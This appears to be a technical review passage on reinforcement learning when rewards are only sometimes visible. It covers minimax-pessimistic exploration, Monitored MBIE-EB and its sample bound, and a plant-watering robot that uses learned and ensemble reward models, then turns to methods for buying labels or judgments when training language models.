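Kazemipour and colleagues define a goal for unsolvable tasks by replacing every reward that the agent can never see with r_min, the lowest value an environment reward can have. A *minimax-optimal policy* is an optimal policy for this altered task. If the agent can see every reward, the task doesn't change, so a minimax-optimal policy is also optimal for the original task.

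Every policy does worst when all hidden rewards are at their lowest possible values. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy collects each one. These weights are never negative, so lowering a hidden reward can't raise the value of any policy. The policy that does best in this worst case therefore has the highest guaranteed return. The agent can expect to earn at least that much, whatever the hidden rewards are.

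The agent needs no probabilities for this, but the designer must supply r_min, and its value can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the robot may also leave copper pots dirty, for a visible loss of 0.8 points each. If r_min is −1, the robot leaves them all dirty, because rinsing and polishing both count as −1. If r_min is −0.5, it washes them.

In the hopeless kitchen, every treatment of every dish counts as −1, so the robot has no reason to prefer one treatment to another. If it could end its shift early, it would do so at once, because each further dish appears to subtract a point.

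### A snake or a treasure chest

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot that can move in three directions. Moving right leads to a snake, moving up leads to some gold bars, and moving left leads to something the robot can never see, which is either a snake or a treasure chest. The table uses the rewards from one of their test worlds.

| Choice | Reward if a snake is on the left | Reward if the chest is on the left |
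|---|---|---|
| Right | −10 | −10 |
| Up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left | −10 | 1 |

The minimax-optimal policy goes up. This is 10.1 points better than going left if there is a snake and 0.9 points worse if there is a chest. Going left would be better on average only if the chance of a chest were above about 92%, so caution is easy to defend here. Kazemipour and colleagues put it as "Better safe than sorry!" in the slides for their conference talk.

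Now suppose the snake subtracts only 1 point and the chest is worth 10. Going left is better on average if the chance of a chest is above 10%, but the minimax-optimal policy still goes up. If the chest is there, a robot that faces this choice a thousand times earns 100 points by going up, when it could have earned 10,000 by going left. It will never find this out, because it would not see the reward even if it went left. Kazemipour and colleagues include a case of this kind in their illustration and accept the loss, on the grounds that the agent could not have known.

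The rule doesn't depend on how likely the chest is or how much it is worth. An agent could use both by giving each possibility a probability and maximising its average return. But no observation would ever correct those probabilities, so the agent could keep acting on a bad guess for the whole task. It could instead choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the original rewards it would go up, risking a regret of 0.9 instead of 10.1, and with the altered ones it would go left, risking 1.1 instead of 9.9. Parisi and colleagues describe the best way to act under such uncertainty as "still a matter of dispute".

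Assuming the worst about hidden rewards is harder to justify when they are common. Suppose a household has no sensors in its hallway, and r_min is −10 because the robot could in principle break something valuable anywhere. Each step through the hallway counts as a loss of 10 points, so the robot will not cross it to earn 1 point at the other end, even though walking down a hallway is harmless. A designer who knows the hallway is safe could set a separate minimum for it. The rule makes most sense where the hidden outcome could be much worse than the alternatives but only slightly better.

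### Separate bonuses for each unknown

An agent doesn't know in advance which rewards it can never see, so it has to look for all of them without searching indefinitely for those that stay hidden. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm for this, *Monitored MBIE-EB*, extends model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), which Strehl and Littman published in 2008. In MBIE-EB, the agent estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for each state and action, and adds β/√N(s, a) to the estimated reward, where N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried action a in state s. It then computes the best policy for this estimated task and follows it.

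A monitored agent has to estimate environment rewards, monitor rewards and transitions, and it gathers evidence about each at a different rate. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore use three bonuses:

R̃(s, a) = R̄ᵉ(sᵉ, aᵉ) + βᵉ/√N(sᵉ, aᵉ) + R̄ᵐ(sᵐ, aᵐ) + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ, aᵐ) + β/√N(s, a)

R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are the average environment and monitor rewards that the agent has seen, and the three β's set the sizes of the bonuses, the last of which is for the transitions. N(sᵉ, aᵉ) rises only when the agent sees the environment reward. If the robot has scrubbed a thousand pans in the dark and four under the light, this count is 4, so its bonus for scrubbing is βᵉ/2. With an ordinary visit count, which would be 1,004, the bonus would be about βᵉ/32.

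With separate counts, the agent also doesn't have to estimate each environment reward again for every monitor state and action, though it still has to learn the transitions for the joint pairs.

### The lowest value for a reward never seen

With these bonuses alone, the agent would never stop trying an action whose reward is permanently hidden, because N(sᵉ, aᵉ) stays at zero and the action keeps its high starting value. Kazemipour and colleagues tested this version in a world with permanently hidden rewards, and the agent endlessly returned to the cells that had them.

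Kazemipour and colleagues therefore reverse the assumption for any environment reward the agent has not yet seen. While N(sᵉ, aᵉ) is zero, r_min replaces R̄ᵉ(sᵉ, aᵉ) and its bonus, but the bonuses for the monitor reward and the transitions remain. Once the agent sees the reward, it returns to the optimistic formula. An agent that plans with these values aims for the minimax-optimal policy, and they call an episode in which it does so an *optimize* episode.

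The new assumption can make the agent give up too early. If the light reveals a grade on only 5% of attempts, the robot will most likely see nothing the first time it scrubs a pan, and scrubbing will then count as −1. In the researchers' tests, an agent with this assumption and no other change did well when every proper attempt revealed the reward, because a single failure then showed that the reward was hidden. The agent failed when only 5% of attempts revealed the reward.

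### Episodes for trying to see rewards

The remedy is a separate kind of episode, an *observe* episode, in which the agent ignores both environment and monitor rewards and tries to see what it has not seen before. It plans with an artificial reward:

R_obs(s, a) = U(N(s, a)) + β_obs/√N(s, a)

The agent drops the term U once it has seen the environment reward for (sᵉ, aᵉ), whatever the monitor was doing at the time. Until then, U(n) is an optimistic estimate of the chance that the next try will reveal the reward, given that n tries have failed. Kazemipour and colleagues calculate it with a method called *KL-UCB*, an upper confidence bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a run of failures, U(n) is the largest chance μ for which

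ln(1/(1 − μ)) ≤ β_KL/n

where β_KL is a constant that sets how confident the agent wants to be. Solving for μ gives U(n) = 1 − e^(−β_KL/n).

If each try succeeds with probability μ, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − μ)ⁿ. U(n) is the highest μ for which this chance is at least e^(−β_KL), which is about 5% when β_KL = 3.

| Failed tries | Highest plausible chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
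| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The estimate never reaches zero, so the agent can never be certain that a reward is permanently hidden. But it falls quickly, dropping below 1% after about 300 failures. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder standard bound, would require 15,000 failures at the same level of confidence, because it doesn't use the fact that the observed success rate is exactly zero.

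The designer also has to decide how many observe episodes to schedule. In Kazemipour and colleagues' proof, a fixed number of them come at the start. In their experiments, the number scheduled by episode k is the logarithm of k to base 1.005. Roughly the first 1,460 episodes are therefore all observe episodes, while the next 8,540 include fewer than 400. In a task with 200 steps per episode, the agent would take about 290,000 steps before it began to exploit what it had learned. As in the tests of Directed Exploration-Exploitation, the reported scores don't count what the agent loses during training.

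### A bound on the number of bad steps

Earlier proofs for Mon-MDPs showed only that an agent eventually learns an optimal policy. Kazemipour and colleagues give the first bound on how long this takes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the agent's policy in the worst-case task is within ε of the best possible at all but about

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, and H is the maximum length of an episode. The new quantity, ρ, is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing an environment reward. If a lit lamp reveals grades on 5% of attempts, ρ is 0.05. Rewards that the agent can never see don't count towards ρ.

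The bound comes from multiplying three numbers:

- There are |S||A| joint pairs to learn about.
- The agent may need about 1/(ρε²(1 − γ)⁴) visits to each, because it needs 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) sightings of a reward and makes 1/ρ attempts per sighting.
- A pair that still matters may be so hard to reach that the agent gets there in only a fraction ε(1 − γ) of its episodes, so each useful visit can take H/(ε(1 − γ)) steps.

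The bound is far too large to predict how long training will take. With 20 states, 5 actions, episodes of 50 steps, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05, it comes to ten trillion steps. It is more useful for comparisons. Halving ε multiplies the bound by eight, and halving ρ doubles it.

The formula is correct only if 1/ρ is at least about |S|. If rewards are easier to see than that, learning the transitions takes longer than learning the rewards, and the proof gives a bound with |S| in place of 1/ρ. With ρ = 1, the published formula implies faster learning than the proof supports.

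A more serious problem arises when ρ is very small, because the number of observe episodes in the proof doesn't depend on ρ. Kazemipour and colleagues argue that by the time the agent has learned the transitions, it also knows approximately how likely it is to see each reward. But the agent can know that this chance is close to zero without ever having seen the reward. Suppose rinsing a pan is worth 0 and scrubbing is worth 1, and that ρ is so small that the agent probably sees neither reward during its observe episodes. The agent then counts both treatments as −1. If it later happens to see the reward for rinsing first, rinsing looks better than scrubbing from then on, and it may rinse pans for ever. For the guarantee to hold in such cases, the number of observe episodes would have to grow with 1/ρ. The schedule in the experiments avoids this problem because it never stops adding observe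 episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues show, for a bandit with k arms, that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ρ. They start from Mannor and Tsitsiklis's theorem that, in some bandits, even a player that sees every reward needs at least a constant times (k/ε²) log(1/δ) pulls to find an arm within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ. If each pull reveals its reward only with probability ρ, the player needs 1/ρ times as many pulls.

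To see why, suppose an algorithm could succeed with fewer pulls. A player who can see every reward could run that algorithm and toss a biased coin before each pull to decide whether the reward would be visible. If not, the player could skip the pull and report ⊥ to the algorithm. The player would then make only a fraction ρ of the algorithm's pulls, which is fewer than the theorem allows. This argument does not account for the other factors in the bound, such as ε³ and (1 − γ)⁵.

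### What makes the agent look twice

If an action always earns the same reward, the agent needs to see that reward only once. If the reward varies, the agent must see it many times, but it drops U from its artificial reward after the first sighting. The environment bonus βᵉ/√N(sᵉ, aᵉ) doesn't give the robot a reason to scrub a pan with the light on, because the formula adds the same bonus when the light is off. The robot can keep collecting the bonus in the dark, where the count never rises and the bonus never shrinks.

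The remaining incentives are the bonuses that depend on how often the agent has used a monitor action or a joint pair. In optimize episodes these are βᵐ/√N(sᵐ, aᵐ) and β/√N(s, a), and in observe episodes β_obs/√N(s, a). They can send the robot back to scrubbing a pan in the light because it has done that less often than scrubbing in the dark. The published proof assumes that the agent makes enough visits to pairs that can reveal the reward, and multiplies the number of visits by ρ to get the number of sightings. It doesn't show that the agent will make those visits instead of taking the same environment action unobserved.

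In the experiments, all these constants started at 0.0005 and grew slowly, to about 0.003 after 10,000 visits to a state. Bonuses of that size can't offset a penalty of 0.2 per request, so after its first tries the agent would repeat a request only in observe episodes. The experiments hardly test whether those repeats are enough, because almost all of their rewards are fixed.

The same loophole undermines a claim about solvable tasks. Kazemipour and colleagues state that if the agent can see every reward somewhere, the optimistic formula needs no further changes and Strehl and Littman's guarantee applies directly. That guarantee requires the agent to see a reward at every visit. Suppose the robot washes one dish per episode, every grade is 1 or −1, scrubbing is better than rinsing by 0.01 on average, and a request subtracts 0.2 points. Requests always work, so the task is solvable.

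Because each episode has one step, γ can be 0, which also makes β zero in the paper's formula. For ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, βᵐ is about 7. The environment bonus is the same with and without a request, so the robot requests a grade only while 7/√N is greater than 0.2, where N is the number of requests so far. It stops after about 1,200 requests, but it would need tens of thousands of grades for each treatment to detect a difference of 0.01 reliably. It therefore has almost an even chance of settling on the worse treatment, and it never requests another grade.

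The plain optimistic version matched Monitored MBIE-EB in the researchers' test of a solvable task. The rewards there were fixed, so the agent had to see each only once. Their program also gives any action with an unseen reward the same high starting value with or without a request, so the penalty doesn't discourage the first look. The full algorithm has a further advantage when rewards vary, because in its observe episodes it keeps returning to joint pairs it has neglected, including those with a request. The proof doesn't count the extra rewards the agent sees this way.

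### River Swim and Bottleneck

Kazemipour and colleagues compared Monitored MBIE-EB with Directed Exploration-Exploitation, the older method that heads for the joint pair with the lowest visit count. They ran each method 30 times with a discount factor of 0.99 and tested the current policy on 100 episodes after every 100 steps.

In River Swim, the row of cells with a current, the researchers left every reward visible, so the comparison tested only exploration. Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than the older method. The researchers attribute this to its use of a model, and note that the task is hard for any method that relies on random actions, as the older method partly does.

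*Bottleneck* is a new grid designed for hidden rewards. The agent can end an episode by staying at the gold bars, which earns 0.1 points, or at the treasure chest, which earns 1. It loses 10 points for moving onto the snake or any of several marked cells, but it can never see the reward for a marked cell. For the other cells, a button switches monitoring on and off, as in the earlier grids. The minimax-optimal policy turns monitoring off if necessary and takes the shortest route to the chest that avoids the snake and the marked cells.

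When the monitor revealed every reward outside the marked cells, the new method found this policy and the older one did not. The older agent started with random reward estimates between −0.1 and 0.1. It never saw a reward in a marked cell, so it never revised its estimates for those cells and kept walking through them.

In a harder version, the monitor revealed a reward on only 5% of the steps when it was on. Monitored MBIE-EB learned much more slowly but still found the minimax-optimal policy. By the end it avoided the marked cells, whose rewards it could never see, and always went to the chest, even though it rarely saw the reward there. The older method did even worse than in the easier version.

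Bottleneck shows the benefit of caution but not its drawback. The marked cells subtract 10 points, which is also the value of r_min, so the agent's worst-case assumption is correct and the minimax-optimal policy is also the best policy. If the marked cells had been harmless shortcuts, the agent would still have detoured around them and earned less than it could have.

### Knowing the monitor in advance

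A designer often knows how the monitor works. The agent can then start with the monitor's rewards, transitions and monitor function, and has to learn only about the environment. In observe episodes, it replaces U with the actual probability of seeing the reward, so it wastes no time on rewards that are permanently hidden. It also needs to count visits only to environment pairs, because it has no uncertainty about the monitor.

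In Bottleneck with 5% visibility, this knowledge cut the average number of steps to the minimax-optimal policy by about 30%. The size of the monitor also no longer mattered much, as an agent that knew the monitor learned at a similar speed whether it could ask for any reward directly or had to pick the one available expert out of four. Directed Exploration-Exploitation can't readily use such knowledge because it has no model of the monitor.

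### How much of the advantage comes from pessimism

Monitored MBIE-EB beat the older method on 43 of the 48 earlier test tasks and matched it on the other five. None of those tasks has permanently hidden rewards, so pessimism can't explain the result. The more likely reasons are Monitored MBIE-EB's model and its separate counts.

A much smaller change also works for hidden rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that Directed Exploration-Exploitation converges to a minimax-optimal policy if every entry in its reward model starts at r_min. It still explores with these low starting values because it explores by visit count. The rewards it can see eventually replace their starting values, and the entries for hidden rewards stay at r_min, as the minimax rule requires. Its failure in the main Bottleneck comparison was therefore largely due to its random starting values.

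When the researchers started the older method at −10 in Bottleneck, Monitored MBIE-EB still learned faster, especially with monitors that have many states and actions. It also learned faster when the monitor revealed rewards only some of the time, and the older method slowed more as the chance of seeing a reward fell. Both methods keep a separate estimate for each environment state and action, so neither can use rewards seen in one cell to estimate a hidden reward in the next.

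## Judging unseen rewards from seen ones

Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the tables of earlier methods with neural networks, which tend to give similar predictions for similar inputs. A network trained on visible rewards can predict the reward whenever the agent sees ⊥, even if the agent can never see that reward. The prediction may be wrong, and the agent cannot check it if the reward is never visible.

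### Two networks with different inputs

The robot waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step it moves in one of four directions, waters its own cell or stays put. The grid holds eight plants in random positions, and each can be fully dry, partly dry or wet. Watering a fully or partly dry plant earns 1 point and makes it one level wetter. Watering a wet plant loses 1 point, and watering bare floor loses 0.2. All plants start fully dry, and at each step there is a 5% chance that a random plant dries by one level. An episode lasts 100 steps, so a perfect robot earns at most about 21 points, 16 from watering every plant twice and about 5 from plants that dry out again.

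The researchers calculate that a table for this task would need more than 10²¹ states if each plant is treated as distinct. If swapping two equally dry plants makes no difference, about 10¹⁷ states remain, which is still far too many to visit.

The robot's input is an 11 × 11 window of cells centred on the robot. Six numbers describe each cell: one for the robot's location, three for the type of plant, one for its dryness and one for walls. Two networks use this input.

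The *reward model* R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) takes the window and the environment action, and predicts the environment reward. It learns only from steps whose reward the robot saw, by reducing the squared difference between the prediction and the reward. The *Q-network* takes the window and the monitor's state, and estimates the value of every joint action. It learns from all steps, by moving its estimate towards

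R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

This update is the same as the tabular reward model's, except that a network replaces each table. The two networks learn at the same time, so the Q-network learns from predictions that are still changing.

The reward model can leave out the monitor's state because the environment reward doesn't depend on it. If the reward model is a neural network, including the monitor's state would also make its predictions worse. Suppose the network had one input that is 1 when monitoring is on and another that is 1 when monitoring is off. If the robot sees rewards only while monitoring is on, the second input is 0 in all the training data. Training cannot adjust weights attached to an input that is always 0, so those weights would keep their random starting values and distort every prediction made while monitoring is off. The Q-network avoids this problem because it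 is trained on steps with monitoring on and steps with monitoring off. It also needs the monitor's state, since the value of an action such as pressing a button depends on whether monitoring is already on.

### Asking for rewards

In the *binary* version of the task, the robot can ask to see the reward at any step, but loses 0.2 points each time. Over ten runs, the robot with the reward model soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. The researchers also tuned each method and scored it by the area under its training curve, which is higher if the robot earns more during training. The best scores were 20.0 for the reward model, 14.3 for counting ⊥ as zero and −0.9 for skipping updates.

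These scores don't fit the paper's text, in which the robot that counted ⊥ as zero asked at every step and the one that skipped updates asked only when it watered a plant. With γ = 0.99, a hundred requests lower the discounted return by 12.7 points, while requests at twenty or so waterings lower it by about 4 at most. The robot that always asked should therefore have scored much worse than the other, but it scored better. In the nine-cell grids, the agent that skipped updates was the one that asked all the time. The two methods may be swapped in the text.

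### Watering the half of the room that nobody grades

The *half-room* version has no requests. Each half of the room has four plants. The robot sees its rewards only in the left half, so the reward model learns only from that half.

After 5 million steps, the robot with the reward model earned nearly as much on the right as on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small difference to the walls, which look different from the two sides. The robot that counted ⊥ as zero watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor. On the right, it counted watering a plant, flooding the floor and standing still as equally good. The robot that skipped updates watered some plants on the right but avoided those near the walls. It did even that well only because its Q-network also carried values over from one half to the other.

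Longer training made the results worse. In the binary version, the robot earned a lower return after about 6 million steps and started asking for rewards again. In the half-room, the decline began after 5 to 7 million steps. The researchers suspect *plasticity loss*, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn, but they treat the evidence as preliminary.

### How a robot can do well on an unsolvable task

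The robot learned a nearly optimal policy in the half-room, even though the half-room is unsolvable. Watering a dry plant on the right might earn or lose 1 point, and the robot would see the same things either way.

The experiment is consistent with the proof because the proof allows any rewards on the right, whereas the experiment used a single reward function that follows the same rule in both halves. The network's predictions also follow the same rule in both halves, so the robot acts on a guess that happens to be right in this room. The task is still unsolvable, because if the researchers had reversed the rewards on the right, the robot would have learned the same policy from the same observations and lost a point nearly every time it watered a dry plant there.

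The guess comes largely from how the designers described the room. Because the window is centred on the robot, a dry plant in the robot's own cell looks much the same in both halves, apart from the walls and other plants in view. The first layers of the network also apply the same small filters across the window. A designer could have built the same guess into a table with one entry for each combination of an action and what the robot's own cell contains. The robot could then see the reward for every entry in the left half, and the task would be solvable.

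A table with a separate entry for every layout of the room contains no such guess. Under the minimax rule of Kazemipour and colleagues, each step on the right would count as −1, so the robot would stay on the left and leave four plants to dry out.

### Cacti that look like plants

The next version adds four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus always loses 1 point, but the robot never sees this because there are no cacti on the left. The three numbers for plant type are (1, 1, 0) for an ordinary plant and (0, 1, 1) for a cactus, so the robot can tell them apart, but it still watered the dry cacti about as often as the plants.

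The network probably made this mistake because it could predict every reward in its training data from dryness alone. On the left, watering earned a point in every cell whose dryness was above zero. Cacti also have a dryness level, so a network relying on dryness would predict points for watering dry cacti too. More training on the left would not have corrected the mistake, since the network's predictions there were already accurate.

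Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this *overgeneralisation* and measure it by the ratio

E[(R̂ − rᵉ)² | r̂ = ⊥] / E[(R̂ − rᵉ)² | r̂ = rᵉ]

The ratio is the reward model's average squared error on steps with an unobserved reward divided by its average squared error on steps with a visible one. A ratio near 1 means the model predicts unseen rewards as well as seen ones, and a ratio far above 1 means the model applies what it has learned in places where that learning doesn't hold. In the half-room, the ratio was 1.004, with a margin of 0.013.

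For the cacti, the ratio was 2.05 × 10⁹, with a margin of 6.83 × 10¹³, more than 30,000 times as large. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the error on seen steps, is almost zero. Suppose watering cacti makes up 1% of the unseen steps and the model predicts 1 instead of −1 for each of them, a squared error of 4. If its other predictions for unseen steps are correct, the mean squared error on unseen steps is 0.04. With an error of 0.0001 on seen steps the ratio is 400, and with an error of 0.00000001 it is 4 million, though the robot waters just as many cacti. The ratio is therefore good for detecting overgeneralisation but poor for measuring the damage it does. Only an experimenter who knows the hidden rewards can calculate it, so a robot in a real house would need another way to detect overgeneralisation.

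### Training against the worst predictions

Disagreement between networks can serve as that warning. If several reward models start from different random weights and learn from the same visible rewards, they will agree about familiar plants. For an unfamiliar plant the data leave the prediction open, so the models tend to differ. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, used such disagreement to make agents cautious in ordinary tasks, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapt the method to hidden rewards. It works as follows:

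1. Train 500 reward models on steps with visible rewards, each from its own random starting weights.
2. Take N of the models and have each predict the reward for the environment state and action in question.
3. Average the k lowest predictions and ignore the rest.
4. Repeat this 50 times with other models from the 500, and average the results.
5. Train the Q-network with this average in place of a single model's prediction.

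The designer sets how cautious the robot is by choosing k and N. Suppose ten models predict these rewards for watering an unfamiliar plant: −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The average of all ten is 0.35, so a *10-of-10* robot would water the plant. The five lowest average −0.22 and the lowest is −0.8, so a *5-of-10* or *1-of-10* robot would leave it alone. For a familiar dry plant, all ten predictions are close to 1, so even a *1-of-10* robot would water it. The robot can therefore keep watering ordinary plants on the right, unlike an agent that assumes the minimum for every hidden reward.

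The original procedure, in *Learning to Be Cautious*, picks the k models under which the current policy as a whole does worst. The steps above, which follow the algorithm in the later paper's appendix, instead pick the lowest predictions separately for each situation, which is more pessimistic. Suppose one model predicts 1 for a first unfamiliar plant and −1 for a second, while another model predicts the reverse. Under either model, watering both plants earns 0 in total. Taking the lower prediction for each plant, −1, gives a total of −2, which neither model predicts.

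### What caution achieved and what it cost

The researchers tested the method in a *botanical garden*. The left half had four ordinary plants and four cacti, so the robot could see the rewards for both. The right half also had four of each, plus four plants with codes that never appeared on the left. The table shows the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs.

| Plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
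|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The robot with one reward model watered the plant coded (1, 0, 0) about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the plant looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The most cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often.

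Most of that drop came from averaging rather than caution. The 10-of-10 robot averages every prediction, so it isn't pessimistic, yet it accounts for 85% of the fall from 4.01 to 0.75. The 4.01 figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

The 10-of-10 robot is therefore the right baseline for measuring how much reward caution gives up. Compared with it, the 1-of-10 robot watered ordinary plants 1.24 fewer times per episode, a drop of 12%, and unfamiliar plants 0.54 fewer times. If each watering of an ordinary plant earns a point, caution is worthwhile only if watering an unfamiliar plant loses more than about 2.3 points on average. For a plant that loses 1 point, as a cactus does, the plain average would have been the better choice. Caution would be easier to justify if the robot could break something valuable.

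Training 500 reward models took 83.3 hours on a fraction of a graphics processor, compared with 3 hours to train a robot for each of the other versions. The cautious planning itself took less than 15 seconds.

The method can't help when all the models make the same mistake. If all of them had learned to judge by dryness alone, they would all predict that a dry cactus needs water. The garden doesn't test this, because the robot there can see what happens when it waters a cactus. Caution also only lowers estimates, so it can't correct one that is already too low. No robot ever watered the plants coded (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and if those plants had needed water, lower estimates would only have reinforced the mistake of not watering them.

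### Buying labels for language models

Developers of language models also have to train on rewards that take a lot of computation to see. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose experiments that would improve other language models. Finding the true reward for a proposal means training a model, so a second language model predicts the gain from records of real experiments, and its prediction serves as the reward. As with the robot's reward model, the predictor may be wrong about proposals unlike any in its records.

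Another approach is to obtain true rewards for a few well-chosen cases. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study this for maths problems in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program rewards those that match a known solution. Writing the solutions is expensive, so some developers treat the model's most common answer as correct, which rewards the model for agreeing with itself. Wang and colleagues found that this improved performance at first, but performance then collapsed as training reinforced wrong majority answers.

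Wang and colleagues let the training program obtain the true solution, or *label*, for 20% of the problems. A label is most useful where it changes the training signal most. Suppose the model writes eight answers, five of them 12 and three of them 15. Without a label, training rewards the most common answer, 12. If 12 is correct, the label changes nothing. If all eight answers are wrong, the label cancels a misleading signal. If 15 is correct, the label reverses the signal, which would otherwise have taught the model to avoid its own correct answers. Wang and colleagues measure the change as the distance between the normalised rewards with and without the label, which is 0, 2.8 and 5.7 in the three cases.

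The program can't calculate this distance before it buys the label, so a method called *CARE* estimates it with two small classifiers. The first estimates how likely each problem's majority answer is to be right, and the program trains on the answers with the highest estimates without buying labels for them. The second estimates the distance for the remaining problems. The program buys labels for those with the highest estimates and discards the rest.

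The researchers trained three models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average percentage scores on six maths tests.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| None, majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
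| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels made almost no difference, because the program still trained on majority answers for the other 80% of problems, including the wrong ones. CARE's advantage comes partly from discarding majority answers. It even did better than a version that chose labels by the true distance but kept every other majority answer. Filling in a missing reward with a bad guess can be worse than skipping the update, whereas in the half-room, where the guesses were good, filling in rewards worked better than skipping.

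The language model can't request labels, and it loses nothing when the program buys one. The classifiers read its answers and internal activations to choose which labels to buy, so its behaviour affects the choice, but training gives it no reason to seek labels or to limit how many the program buys.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that chooses which two responses to show a judge, who picks the better one. For each prompt, a model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. A reward model with 100 separate output networks predicts the judge's choice for every pair, and the algorithm submits the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. Unlike the cautious robot, which avoids plants on which its reward models disagree, this algorithm uses disagreement to decide what to ask. For one prompt about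 the sentiment of a comment, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. Choosing pairs accounts for only part of the gain, because the new method, unlike the standard one, also updates the model continually during training. Another language model judged the pairs in place of people. The paper's claim of a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. The algorithm submits one pair for every prompt, so it chooses what the judge compares but not whether to ask for a judgment.

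That decision is central to *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026), where an algorithm has several cheap, fallible checkers for a language model's answers and one expensive source of ground truth. It uses a cheap checker in most rounds and saves the expensive source for uncertain ones. The algorithm always has access to each checker's cost, but it gets feedback on a checker's reliability only when it queries the expensive source, much like an agent in a bandit with a query cost. Again, the algorithm makes the choice, not the model that writes the answers.

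*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent more control over the feedback it gets. After each episode, the agent asks people to judge only the states and actions it is least sure about. But it asks about actions it has already taken, which a Mon-MDP doesn't allow, so it never has to turn on a light or fetch a sensor before it acts.
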